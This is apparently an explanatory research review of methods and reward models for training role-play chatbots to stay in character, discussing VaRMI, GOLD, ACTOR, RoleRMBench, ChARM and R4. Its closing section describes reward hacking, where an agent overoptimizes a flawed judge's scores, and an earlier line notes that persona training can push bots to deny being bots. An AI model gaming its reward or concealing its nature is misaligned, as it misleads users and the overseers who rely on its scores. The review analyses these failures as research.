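The labels came from a second dataset, *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018), which sorted 310,110 pairs of PersonaChat sentences into agreeing, contradictory and unrelated pairs. Workers reduced each persona sentence to a short fact, such as (I, have pet, dog). Software then attached these facts to lines of chat with similar wording, and rules compared the facts to label each pair. For instance, a line about being short contradicts "i am 7 foot tall". "I'm a lawyer" also counts as contradicting "i'm a doctor", because the same person is unlikely to say both.

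These labels are fairly noisy. Three annotators checked each of 16,500 test pairs, and at least two agreed with the label for only 12,376 (75%).

Shea and Yu combined the two datasets. They took a reply from a PersonaChat conversation and added a sentence to the speaker's persona that either agreed with the reply (reward +1) or contradicted it (reward −1). In one example, the persona includes "i was born in london" and the speaker mentions growing up in a very small town, so the reward is −1. They also deleted other persona sentences that might clash with the new one, left out unrelated pairs, and used a classifier to catch what the short facts had missed.

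In this design, crowd workers wrote both the rewarded and the punished replies, so the chatbot couldn't learn to tell them apart by who wrote them. This avoids a weakness of the Harry Potter test set.

All the replies came from PersonaChat's training split, and Shea and Yu measured the results on other conversations. Their experiment therefore supports training on labels of this kind, but doesn't show what happens when the labels come from a test set.

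### Learning from other people's replies

The chatbot was the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's BlenderBot 3, which had already learned to imitate PersonaChat. For each word $a$ in a reply, the update to the policy is proportional to

$$w\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}$$

Here $s$ is the persona, the conversation and the reply so far, and $r$ is the reply's reward. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ is the direction that makes the word more likely, so a negative reward makes it less likely.

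The importance weight $w$ corrects for the reply coming from someone other than the chatbot. It is a word's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the original writer, $\pi_b$. If the crowd workers used a word twice as often as the chatbot would, a weight of 0.5 cancels out the difference.

Nobody knows $\pi_b$ for a crowd of strangers, so Shea and Yu tried two assumptions. One comes from GOLD, a method Pang and He introduced in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) for tasks such as summarisation and translation. GOLD assumes that all the replies in the data were equally likely, which makes the denominator constant and leaves $w = \pi$. A word with probability 0.6 then gets 12 times the weight of a word with probability 0.05, so training concentrates on wording the model is already likely to produce.

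Pang and He chose this because it makes the output more reliable, though less varied. When they used GOLD to train a model to write questions, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written questions, rose from 14.23 to as much as 16.10. But perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to human text, rose from 29 to 158.

Shea and Yu's method, VaRMI, uses a weight of 1 for rewarded replies and keeps $w = \pi$ for punished ones. They argue that imitation training has already brought the chatbot close to the people who wrote the good replies, so the ratio should be near 1. For punished replies, $w = \pi$ more strongly corrects contradictions the chatbot is likely to produce than ones it would never write. VaRMI also halved the relative spread of the weights, from 3.81 to 1.91, which should make training steadier.

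### Equal rankings, different conversations

Shea and Yu first had each model rank 31 possible next replies in 542 conversations. The candidates were the real reply, ten that agreed with the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten that did neither. Then 90 people, mostly college students, each chatted with one of three bots for at least seven turns. Afterwards they saw the bot's persona and rated how well the bot had represented it and how good the conversation was. (Shea and Yu told them beforehand that they would be talking to a bot, because training on a human persona encourages a bot to deny being one.)

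| Model | Real reply ranked first | Contradiction ranked first | Consistency (1–5) | Quality (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 30.6% | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With GOLD | 37.5% | 19.9% | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| With VaRMI | 37.6% | 20.3% | 3.97 | 3.33 |

The two methods scored almost the same on the ranking test. In conversation, GOLD scored highest for consistency but lowest for quality, below the chatbot without the extra training.

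Several users of the GOLD bot complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona instead. Some said the conversation felt almost scripted. One GOLD bot played a devout Catholic nurse whose favourite food was pizza. When the user asked how often it went to confession, it answered "Every time i eat pizza", and it was still talking about pizza several turns later.

The VaRMI bots sometimes did this too. One of them kept mentioning ice cream after the user told it to stop, and when the user asked what colour to wear to a party, it asked what colour the ice cream was. The original BlenderBot 3 had the opposite problem. It claimed to be a professional musician, then said it had never learned an instrument because its parents were police officers.

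One explanation is that the reward did not penalise replies that ignored the other person. All 42,000 replies in the data were things a person had said at that point in a conversation, so few of them did this.

The losses on held-out replies point to another possible explanation for the drop in quality. VaRMI made good replies a little more likely and bad ones much less likely. GOLD made both kinds less likely, especially the bad ones. This improved the ranking, which depends only on the order of the candidates, but it also left the chatbot less likely to write good replies. Shea and Yu didn't test whether this was the cause.

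With 30 people per bot, the averages are rough. GOLD's 0.43 drop in quality is about one and a half standard errors, and VaRMI's 0.13 gain is half of one. Shea and Yu report that VaRMI's gain became statistically significant after a correction for generous and harsh raters. But each person rated only one bot, so the correction has little data to separate a rater's generosity from the bot's quality, and the uncertainty on each corrected score (about 0.27) is larger than the corrected gain (0.17). So it isn't clear that VaRMI improved the conversations. GOLD's gain in consistency is significant even in the raw scores, and the complaints make its drop in quality easier to believe.

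Shea and Yu suggest that the ideal consistency score may be closer to VaRMI's 3.97 than to GOLD's 4.30, because it can be unnatural to bring up one's whole persona in a seven-turn chat.

The ranking gains call for some caution too, because the same rules produced the labels for both training and the ranking test. Welleck and colleagues also drew some of the test's candidates from PersonaChat's training set, so the chatbot may have seen a few of them before.

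Shea and Yu also trained a version of BlenderBot 3 that wrote new replies during training, with a classifier supplying the rewards. It ranked the real reply first 27.5% of the time, no better than the original. A better classifier might have changed this result, so it doesn't show that training on fixed data works better than training on new replies. The classifier had learned from general text, and Welleck and colleagues had found that a model trained on sentence pairs from image captions got 47% of dialogue pairs right, while the same kind of model trained on dialogue got 90%.

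Welleck and colleagues had used their labels only for reranking, with a classifier that ranked contradictory candidates lower. In 100 conversations per model, the share of contradictory replies fell from 25% to 16%, after a similar correction for differences between raters. Later work on personas, which *MoCoRP* (2025) briefly surveys, went back to changing the model. BoB, for example, learned from a non-dialogue dataset of contradictions to make contradictory text less likely.

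### Fresh replies from fixed scores

Zhou and colleagues used the human scores in CharacterBench's training set in two ways, both with CharacterGLM-6B, a small role-playing model. First they fine-tuned it on the 7,471 replies with the highest scores, which made no measurable difference. When ten annotators compared the fine-tuned model with the original, the fine-tuned model won 38.4% of the comparisons and lost 38.7%.

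Their other method was DPO on the fine-tuned model's own replies, graded by CharacterJudge, a judge model trained on the human scores. They generated ten replies to each of a random fifth of the training scripts and kept 3,679 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points (one point for the morality questions, which use a two-point scale). The resulting model won 42.2% of comparisons with the original and lost 34.3%.

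People graded the finished model. Zhou and colleagues had each annotator chat with two characters for 20 turns and pick the better of two models' replies at every turn, and the chosen reply continued the conversation. Grades from CharacterJudge would have been weak evidence, because a model trained on one judge's preferences will tend to score well with that judge, whether or not anyone else would notice an improvement. CharacterJudge's mistakes could still have made the training worse, but they couldn't have inflated the final score.

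The gain is small, though. Ten annotators, two characters and 20 turns make about 400 judgments per comparison, which gives the 7.9-point lead a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because turns from the same conversation aren't independent. Zhou and colleagues call the improvement significant, which seems a little strong.

Unlike the fine-tuning, the DPO training used the model's own replies and included bad examples. Either difference could explain why it worked better, so we can't conclude that fixed replies don't work and fresh ones do. Zhou and colleagues don't report a DPO run on pairs made directly from the human-scored replies, which would have separated the two explanations and been the closest match to training on the Harry Potter pairs.

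### Choosing a behaviour and writing one

*ACTOR* has a far larger fixed dataset of paired real and invented behaviour, which covers actions as well as speech. In the main test, the model receives the character's profile, their earlier behaviour and the current scene, and must pick the real next behaviour from four options.

In one item, a cold and miserly man has reformed, and his clerk arrives late for work. The story is recognisably *A Christmas Carol*, even without the names. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model picked the option in which the man punishes the clerk. After training, it picked the one in which he raises the clerk's salary.

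Across 17,560 such items, training raised this model's accuracy from 71.3% to 80.2%. The 14-billion-parameter version improved from 77.0% to 86.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 69.2% to 78.0%. The gains were between 7 and 9 percentage points on 28 books left out of training, so the models had learned more than the plots of particular novels.

The trained models may have learned about more than character. In one printed item, the correct option has a chambermaid promise "Certainly not", while in the other three she speaks greedily, haughtily and eagerly. In another, the correct answer is that a young man behaves agreeably, and the wrong ones involve open disdain, slavish deference and ardent presumption. A model could get both right by picking the least dramatic option. These are only two items, and the untrained models could use the same clue. But a language model wrote the wrong options in the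 training data as well as the test, so training could easily strengthen a habit of picking the least dramatic one. Measuring accuracy on the options alone, without the scene or profile, would show how much the clue matters.

*ACTOR* also tests the models in open-ended scenes, using CoSER's method with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The average score rose after training for all three models, roughly doubling for the smaller Qwen model, from 10.4 to 22.0. The larger Qwen model was the best at choosing behaviours, but in these scenes, where it had to write them, its character fidelity score fell from 42.95 to 38.50.

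A scene from *Wuthering Heights* shows one way this can happen. The smaller trained model kept to the conflict better than the untrained one, but in some turns its housekeeper, Ellen Dean, seemed to be Heathcliff. The judge gave the trained model's version a higher average score than the untrained model's (47.5 against 23.75) but a lower fidelity score (42.5 against 62.5). Training a model to choose among four behaviours for a named character gives it no practice at keeping two speakers apart.

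CoSER-8B, which learned from dialogue in novels, picked the right behaviour only 57% of the time, well below the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. But in open-ended scenes, its average score was nearly twice as high as the Qwen model's.

### Why a better ranking may not mean better writing

As *ACTOR* warns, DPO can widen the gap between two replies without making the good one more likely. Suppose the good reply starts with a log-probability of −20 and the bad one with −21, and training lowers them to −24 and −31. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to

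$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (-4) - 0.1 \times (-10)\big) = -\log \sigma(0.6) \approx 0.44$$

By this measure the model has improved, but it is now about 55 times less likely to write the good reply ($e^{4} \approx 55$).

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that after ordinary DPO, the preferred and rejected replies both became much less likely, on test data as well as training data. The paper identifies similarity between the two replies as an important cause.

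*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the lost probability can go to replies other than the preferred one that the model was already likely to give. In some of *Unintentional Unalignment*'s experiments, where the preferred and rejected answers were single words with similar meanings, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred answer. The paper adds that displacement isn't always a problem. It would presumably do little harm if the probability went to other good replies.

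This is awkward for character data because the pairs most informative about a character are often the most similar. In the zoo scene, Harry's denial and ChatGPT's honest answer are both short, calm replies to the same question. Training on them could make both replies less likely and some unlabelled third reply more likely.

The imitation loss that *ACTOR* adds to DPO counteracts this. If the good reply in the calculation is 13 tokens long, its average loss per token rises by $4/13 \approx 0.31$ when its log-probability drops from −20 to −24. With $\alpha = 1$, as in the Qwen models, this increase is larger than the 0.26 fall in the DPO loss, so the total loss rises. With the Llama model's $\alpha = 0.25$, the imitation loss adds only 0.08, and the change would still lower the total loss.

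The extra term therefore discourages the problem but doesn't prevent it entirely. *ACTOR* doesn't compare its models with ones trained by plain DPO, so it's unknown how much the term contributed to the results.

### From tens of thousands of labels to 149 scenes

Given these experiments, it is reasonable to expect some benefit from tens of thousands of fixed character labels. The Harry Potter test set has only 149 scenes. Shea and Yu had about 280 replies for each of those scenes, and *ACTOR* had about 1,800 pairs for each. Zhou and colleagues used 3,679 pairs, which is closer to the test set's size, but the judge that selected them was trained on 19,609 scored replies. None of the three studies reports how the results change with less data, so we can't extrapolate from them to 149 scenes.

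Wrong labels also do less harm in a large dataset. The same kinds of contradiction, about jobs, pets and family, recur throughout PersonaChat, so many correct labels outweigh a wrong one. If a quarter of the Harry Potter labels were wrong, about 37 scenes would be mislabelled, and there may be no other scene that tests the same point about Harry.

The kind of label also matters. Whether a reply contradicts "i have a dog" is mostly a question of fact, and a model can apply what it learns to any persona that mentions a pet. Deciding whether Harry would admit to talking to a snake requires a judgment about one boy in one situation. *ACTOR* comes closer to this kind of judgment, but it has 3,939 characters to learn from.

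Testing the effect of dataset size directly would take little compute. Shea and Yu needed about eight and a half hours for one pass through their data on two graphics cards, so a pass through 149 of their replies would take about two minutes. Someone could train on 149 replies, then 1,000, then 10,000, and see where the benefit appears. With 149, the chatbot would most likely either barely change or, after many passes, memorise the replies. The ranking test would be the easiest way to compare the results, but people would also need to chat with the bots because the test couldn't distinguish GOLD from VaRMI.

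## Do reward models trained on character data judge new dialogues well?

A reward model trained on character data can judge new dialogues quite well if they come from the same sources as its training data. It does much worse on unfamiliar characters, and its accuracy can change a lot when another team chooses the pairs. This matters because an agent in training writes replies that no annotator has seen.

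### RoleRMBench

RoleRMBench, which Ding and colleagues released in December 2025, measures how often a reward model gives a higher score to the better of two replies. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The pairs come from the test and validation portions of CoSER, RoleMRC, CharacterBench and CharacterEval. Ding and colleagues kept any existing preference pairs. Where a dataset had none, they used DeepSeek-V3.1, a general language model, to write alternative replies. They also used it to restyle the original replies, so that writing style wouldn't reveal which ones were original, and to remove unsuitable pairs.

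Three annotators then compared the replies along seven dimensions: narrative, scene transitions, role consistency, instruction following, safety, coherence over several turns, and attractiveness (how engaging the reply is). They kept a pair only if one reply was better on at least one dimension and no worse on the others. Of 1,000 candidate pairs, 713 passed the automatic filter, and the annotators kept 172 of those.

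| Judge | Overall | Role consistency | Instruction following | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharacterRM | 61.1% | 56.3% | 72.0% | 52.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward (best general reward model) | 70.6% | 67.6% | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 82.0% | 60.2% |
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 80.3% | 94.0% | 91.5% |

CharacterRM is the closest existing thing to a reward model trained on a character benchmark's labels. Tu and colleagues trained it on the human scores in CharacterEval, and other papers that use that benchmark, such as *CPO*, now get their scores from it. On RoleRMBench, CharacterRM scored above chance overall but below ten general-purpose reward models.

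The percentages imply that the benchmark has about 431 pairs, with 50 to 71 per dimension. CharacterRM therefore got 31 of 59 safety pairs right, which is about what guessing would give. This is unsurprising, since none of the twelve qualities in CharacterEval is about safety. Its score on role consistency (40 out of 71) is also compatible with guessing, which is harder to explain because five of the twelve qualities concern fidelity to the character. Part of the reason may be that CharacterEval is in Chinese, while CoSER's books are in English.

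On average, existing reward models did worst on role consistency. In Ding and colleagues' results, the 17 existing models averaged about 57% on role consistency and 60% on narrative, although the paper singles out narrative as the weak spot.

One likely reason is that general reward models learn a single standard for a good reply, whereas the right reply for Hermione may be wrong for Snape. They have similar trouble outside role-play. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts that call for different preferences, and the best one picked the right reply from a set of candidates only 49% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises the usual benchmarks for relying on general criteria such as correctness and helpfulness.

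GPT-5 and GPT-4o are LLM judges, language models prompted to grade or compare replies. Ding and colleagues had each model choose between the replies and separately rate them from 0 to 9, and reported whichever method worked better. There are too few pairs to conclude much from the gap between the two models. Both are old, and current models may well do better.

### Learning from rankings

Ding and colleagues built their own reward model, RoleRM, on Llama 3.1 8B. Annotators ranked five candidate replies for each of about 35,000 conversations. Ding and colleagues compared three ways of splitting each ranking into pairs: neighbouring replies only, the best and worst replies against every other reply, and all possible pairs.

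Training on neighbouring pairs didn't converge reliably. Ding and colleagues blame the small differences between neighbours, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows how this could happen. If the true scores of the five replies were spaced 0.4 apart, annotators would put two neighbours in the right order with probability $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$, so about four in ten of those labels would be wrong. They would put the best reply above the worst with probability $\sigma(1.6) \approx 0.83$.

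The neighbouring pairs also carry less information. If two replies are a distance $d$ apart and the better one wins with probability $p$, one comparison carries information proportional to

$$d^2\,p(1-p)$$

about how far apart the reward model should set the scores. This comes to 0.038 for neighbours and 0.36 for the best and worst replies, so one comparison of the extremes is worth about nine comparisons of neighbours. With neighbouring pairs alone, the reward model also never compares the best reply directly with the worst, so small errors can add up along the ranking.

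The other two methods worked better but were still unstable. With all pairs, accuracy rose for two passes through the data and dipped in the third. With the best and worst replies, it rose early and then fluctuated.

Ding and colleagues then filtered the labels by majority vote and a second check, which made training steadier. Several experts together rechecked only the best and worst replies in the doubtful rankings and dropped the cases they couldn't settle. Putting the confirmed cases back improved the results further.

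Filtering helps because a wrong label has more influence than a right one. If the reward model scores one reply 2 points above another, a label that agrees with that ranking produces a correction of $1-\sigma(2) \approx 0.12$, while one that disagrees produces a correction of 0.88, so one wrong label cancels about seven right ones.

Ding and colleagues report no run on filtered neighbouring pairs, so those pairs may have failed because the replies were too similar or because the labels were too noisy. Either way, training on near misses is risky. The pairs most informative about a character may each need several careful annotators.

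### How much of the 88% is familiarity?

RoleRM beats the best general reward model by about 18 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of "over 24%". With 431 pairs, the margin of error on RoleRM's score is about 3 points, so the lead is too large to be due to chance.

Familiarity might explain some of it. The final training data included about 205,000 pairs from the rankings, around 106,000 general preference pairs, and 50,000 samples from the same four datasets that supplied the benchmark. Ding and colleagues say the training and test data are strictly disjoint, and there is no reason to doubt this, but disjoint dialogues can share characters. CoSER's test scenes come from the last tenth of each book, so a reward model trained on the rest has already seen many of the characters in them.

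The annotation rules overlap too. The guidelines for ranking the training replies include the same seven dimensions as the benchmark, so RoleRM was trained on thousands of examples of what the test would reward, while the general reward models had none. The overlap is fair, since a developer wants a reward model that has learned the developer's own standards, but it means the 18 points reflect both better judgment of role-play and a closer fit to these particular rules.

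Some of the annotation guidelines are debatable. They tell annotators to favour emotional intelligence and empathy, and a reply can be labelled worst if it halts the conversation. If Snape finds Harry out of bed and orders him back to his dormitory, the reply fits Snape's character very well, but it shows no empathy and ends the conversation. An annotator might still rank it highly, because the guidelines also ask for fidelity to the character. But a reward model trained on many rankings made under these guidelines could still learn to prefer replies that make Snape kinder and more talkative.

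The pairs may also contain traces of how Ding and colleagues made them. They describe the good replies as restyled human writing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote many of the bad ones. The team prepared the role-play training datasets in a similar way, so RoleRM could have learned to recognise restyled human writing. Restyling reduced the human annotators' disagreement rate from 14.2% to 2.8%, but a neural network may detect traces that people miss. Scoring the replies without their context would test for this.

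CharacterRM learned from CharacterEval and still got only 61%, so training on data from the same source as the test isn't enough for a high score. The next step is to test RoleRM on pairs from a fifth dataset, labeled by annotators who follow different rules. Ding and colleagues report no such test. They also didn't train an agent with RoleRM, so its effect on role-play is unknown.

### Unfamiliar characters

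Fang and colleagues' ChARM paper (May 2025, later retitled *Act-Adaptive Margin*) tested two reward models against human labels, both on characters from the training set and on new ones. One model scores consistency and the other attractiveness, and both are built on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training of the consistency model | Known characters | New characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 62.2% | 50.8% |
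| With the adaptive margin | 67.4% | 62.6% |
| With the margin and an imitation loss | 73.8% | 63.4% |
| With self-training as well (ChARM) | 74.4% | 64.4% |

With the ordinary loss, the reward model was no better than guessing on new characters. The attractiveness model was almost as bad, at 52.0%. This is discouraging for small character datasets, because nearly 5,000 expert labels didn't produce a model that could generally judge whether a reply fits its speaker.

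ChARM's main change is to subtract a margin $M$ from the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - M\big), \qquad M = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss. The reward model can still assign probabilities to text, and the loss is low when it gives the reply a high probability. If the preferred reply has a lower loss than the rejected one, $M$ is positive and the scores have to be further apart. If the rejected reply has the lower loss, $M$ is negative and training treats the label as doubtful.

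If the preferred reply scores 0.8 higher, the size of the correction is 0.31 without a margin, 0.43 with $M = 0.5$, and 0.21 with $M = -0.5$. Fang and colleagues also add the imitation loss, with a weight of 0.01, to keep the model from losing its ability to write in character.

The margin seems a sensible defence against bad labels, but it could also weaken the effect of the most useful ones. In the Harry Potter zoo scene, a language model would probably score ChatGPT's fluent "I was just asking where it came from" as more natural than the annotators' "please stop targeting me". $M$ would then be negative, and the reward model would learn less from a pair that contains real information about Harry. As Fang and colleagues write the formula, the imitation loss also sums over the words in a reply, so a longer rejected reply tends to get a larger margin.

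Even so, the margin accounted for most of the improvement on new characters, while the imitation loss mainly helped with known ones. Overall, ChARM beat the ordinary loss by about 13 percentage points for both reward models, but it was still about 10 points worse on new characters than on known ones.

Self-training contributed little. Fang and colleagues use the reward model to score a pool of 20,000 unlabelled pairs, and add those with a high sum of score difference and margin directly to the training set. For the pairs with the lowest sums, they make the rejected reply worse, for example by swapping the profile, as with Snape and Hermione. This makes a doubtful label reliable, but also very easy to learn.

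Four rounds of self-training raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 62.1% when the model started with 2,250 labelled pairs. When it started with 4,800, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to fit its own noisy labels.

These figures also give a rare indication of how much data a character reward model needs. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher with twice as many labelled pairs, a difference within the margin of error.

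### Does a better reward model make a better agent?

Fang and colleagues used their reward models to choose pairs for DPO, with 3,432 dialogues in each language. On CharacterEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent scored 3.25 out of 5 before training, 3.26 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 3.58 with ChARM.

On their own benchmark, which GPT-4o judges, training with the ordinary reward model slightly lowered this agent's score, from 3.87 to 3.76 in Chinese and from 3.83 to 3.73 in English. Training with ChARM raised it to 3.91 in both languages. So training a small agent with a poor reward model can be worse than not training it. The 32-billion-parameter agent improved with either reward model, but more with ChARM.

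Five people also compared the larger ChARM agent with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a commercial role-playing model on 200 dialogue contexts, and preferred the ChARM agent to all three. This is good evidence that the agent was strong for its time. But the comparison left out the untrained Qwen model and the one trained with the ordinary reward, so it doesn't show how much of that strength came from ChARM.

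### A reward model that looks things up

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *R4*, built a reward model that looks up a character before choosing the better of two replies. It writes out some reasoning, searches a database about the character and reads the top three results. GPT-4o built the database from the novels, with entries on events, feelings, motives and notable lines.

The evidence for this design is a test of CharacterRM on six characters, with 100 pairs for each. Its agreement with people was 0.87 for the two main characters, Harry Potter and Lu Mingfei (the hero of the Chinese series *Dragon Raja*), and 0.61 for the four secondary ones. Adding background material raised its agreement from 0.70 to 0.79.

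Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the first gap to how much models have read about each character. That is plausible, but one of the four secondary characters was Snape, who is well known. They reviewed the pairs themselves, so outside annotators might have got different numbers.

They trained the R4 reward model with GRPO on about 15,000 labelled pairs. Its own reward during this training was

$$r = r_{\mathrm{ans}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{fmt}} + 0.1\,r_{\mathrm{ans}}\,r_{\mathrm{cons}} - 0.05\,(1 - r_{\mathrm{ans}})$$

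where $r_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is 1 for choosing the right reply and 0 otherwise, $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is 1 for the correct format, and $r_{\mathrm{cons}}$ measures whether the reasoning supports the choice. A correct, well-supported answer earns 1.2. A wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.05, however well the reasoning supports it.

R4 matched human judgments on 87% of 1,000 further pairs. Agreement fell to 82.4% without search and to 76.3% without reasoning, so reasoning helped more than search. CharacterRM matched human judgments on 72.9% of the pairs.

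That is well above CharacterRM's 61.1% on RoleRMBench, so accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are tested. R4's 87% and RoleRM's 88% therefore don't show that the two are equally good.

To train an agent, R4 compares the agent's replies to the same prompt two at a time, and each reply's score is the share of comparisons it wins. With five replies and consistent verdicts, the scores are always 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, even if the replies are almost equally good. A judge that scored each reply separately could give them equal scores, so training would not favor any of them. With R4, near-ties affect training as strongly as clear wins, although the judge is probably least reliable on near-ties.

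The resulting 32-billion-parameter agent scored 64.6 out of 100 for character consistency on CharacterEval, against 53.4 for the untrained model with the same database. An agent trained with CharacterRM as the reward scored only 46.9. This is strange because CharacterRM normally produces CharacterEval's scores, so training an agent on its scores should raise them. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the agent and the reward model have to be designed together, but a problem with how they used CharacterRM seems at least as likely an explanation.

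CharacterEval isn't a fully independent test of R4 either. It supplied about 4,000 of the training pairs, and CharacterRM was one of three models that voted on the labels of another 10,000. The human evaluation is more convincing. Three annotators ranked replies in 500 dialogues and put R4's first 68.2% of the time, against 21.6% for GPT-4o and 10.2% for CharacterGLM-6B. Like Fang and colleagues' human test, it doesn't compare the trained agent with the same agent before training.

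### Can a language model tell who is speaking?

Many developers don't train a reward model at all and simply prompt a general language model to judge. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, tested a skill that such judges ought to have. The model sees two turns of dialogue from a novel or script, is told who speaks first, and has to pick the second speaker from four profiles. (A third set of items uses educational videos and asks which of five levels of expertise the second speaker has.)

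On PersonaEval, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%. No one seems to have published scores for 2026 models, so the gap between models and people may be much smaller now.

In one item, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other speaker tells Harry he is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. The options for this speaker are Hermione, Ginny, Ron and Harry himself. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron, the correct answer, 10%. Its reasoning was that the measured tone didn't suit Ron, and it missed the clue in Harry's thoughts.

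This is worth testing even though a judge in a role-play evaluation already knows who is speaking. A judge that finds Ron's real line more typical of Hermione would probably score it as a poor imitation of Ron. An agent trained on such scores would learn to play an exaggerated Ron who never says anything measured.

People and models weren't tested on the same set of items. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues kept only items where another model, Qwen-max, gave the right answer no more than 50% confidence, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary dialogue. They showed the volunteers only items that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, and argue that people would do even better on the whole benchmark. That could be right, but a good model should be unsure about truly ambiguous items, so choosing confident mistakes probably left out many of these, which people might also find hard.

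Training on role-play data didn't help, so playing a character and judging one seem to be fairly separate skills. ByteDance's role-playing versions of its Doubao models were worse at this task than the general versions they came from, and CoSER's 8-billion-parameter model couldn't follow the instructions well enough to produce usable answers. Models trained to reason did best, which fits R4's results.

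An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* used Qwen3-30B to score replies during training. Five PhD candidates then compared the trained agents with other versions on 20 CoSER scenes, and the trained agents won 70% of the comparisons with the untrained ones. However, the annotators used the same four criteria as the judge's scoring guide, so they were looking for the same qualities that training had rewarded.

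Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pairs, which helps explain why this can work. If a judge is right 61% of the time, 100 pairs will contain about 22 more right labels than wrong ones. At 88%, they will contain about 76 more. The weaker judge would therefore need roughly $(76/22)^2 \approx 12$ times as many pairs to give an equally clear signal. This works only if the mistakes are random. If a judge always prefers the more exaggerated Ron, more data will only teach the policy to exploit that preference.

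### When annotators disagree

Errors in human labels limit how often a reward model can agree with them. If each annotator independently reaches the best verdict 85% of the time, a perfect reward model would agree with one annotator's labels only 85% of the time. With a majority vote of three, the figure rises to $0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 94\%$. Fang and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed with each other, so part of ChARM's measured error may come from noise in the test labels.

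Disagreement fell after Ding and colleagues restyled the replies, which suggests that most of the original disagreement in that data came from writing style rather than character. Annotators had sometimes chosen the wrong reply because the human-written one looked less polished. Restyling the good replies in the Harry Potter test set might help for the same reason, as long as the new wording still sounds like Harry.

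Agreement on absolute scores is harder to reach. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an LLM judge's scores for dialogue quality with one author's on 50 items. On a five-point scale, the judge and the author gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point of each other 94% of the time. Even a one-point difference can matter a great deal in GRPO. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2, giving the best reply a 3 by mistake would cut its advantage from 1.58 to 0.5, the same as the three average replies.

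Filtering for agreement makes a reward model more reliable on clear cases, but it also removes the pairs where one reply is more faithful and the other more engaging. RoleRMBench excludes such trade-offs by design, since the better reply can't be worse on any dimension. Accuracy of 88% on clear cases is therefore little evidence of how the reward model will score the trade-offs that an agent constantly produces during training.

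One alternative is to keep the contested pairs and record the votes. The prompt for an LLM judge in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) reserves the middle score for replies that are mixed, borderline or uncertain, but an ordinary preference pair has no such option. If a share $q$ of the annotators prefer the first reply, and $d$ is its score minus the other's, the loss can be

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-d)$$

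When the vote is two to one, this loss is lowest at $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the reward model learns a modest preference. When the vote is unanimous, it is the ordinary loss, which keeps pushing the scores apart. The method needs the individual votes, but the Harry Potter test set appears to contain only the merged choice.

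## What goes wrong when an agent is pushed toward a fidelity score?

Training on a judge's scores can be risky even if the judge is usually right. Training pushes the agent toward the replies that score highest, including some that the judge overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target.

Suppose a reward model scores Snape's lines slightly too high whenever they mention potions. The error hardly matters while he mentions them occasionally, but training rewards each mention, so the agent brings them up more and more, until Snape talks about potions even when he is sending Harry to bed. By then the agent plays Snape worse than it did before training, even though its score is higher than ever.

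### How far is too far?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when training on a reward model's scores stops improving a policy and starts making it worse. Having people rate replies at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a proxy reward model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained the policy on the proxy's scores. Finally, they used the gold model to measure how much the policy had actually improved or declined.

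With reinforcement learning, the true improvement followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on things such as the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of its training data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the improvement peaks at 1.36 when $d \approx 2.72$, a divergence of about 7.4. It shrinks to 0.98 at a divergence of 25, slightly less than at a divergence of 1, and falls to zero at about 55. With a worse reward model, say $b = 0.7$, the improvement peaks at 1.07, at a divergence of only 2.4. A developer who watches only the proxy's score will miss the peak, because that score can keep rising after it.

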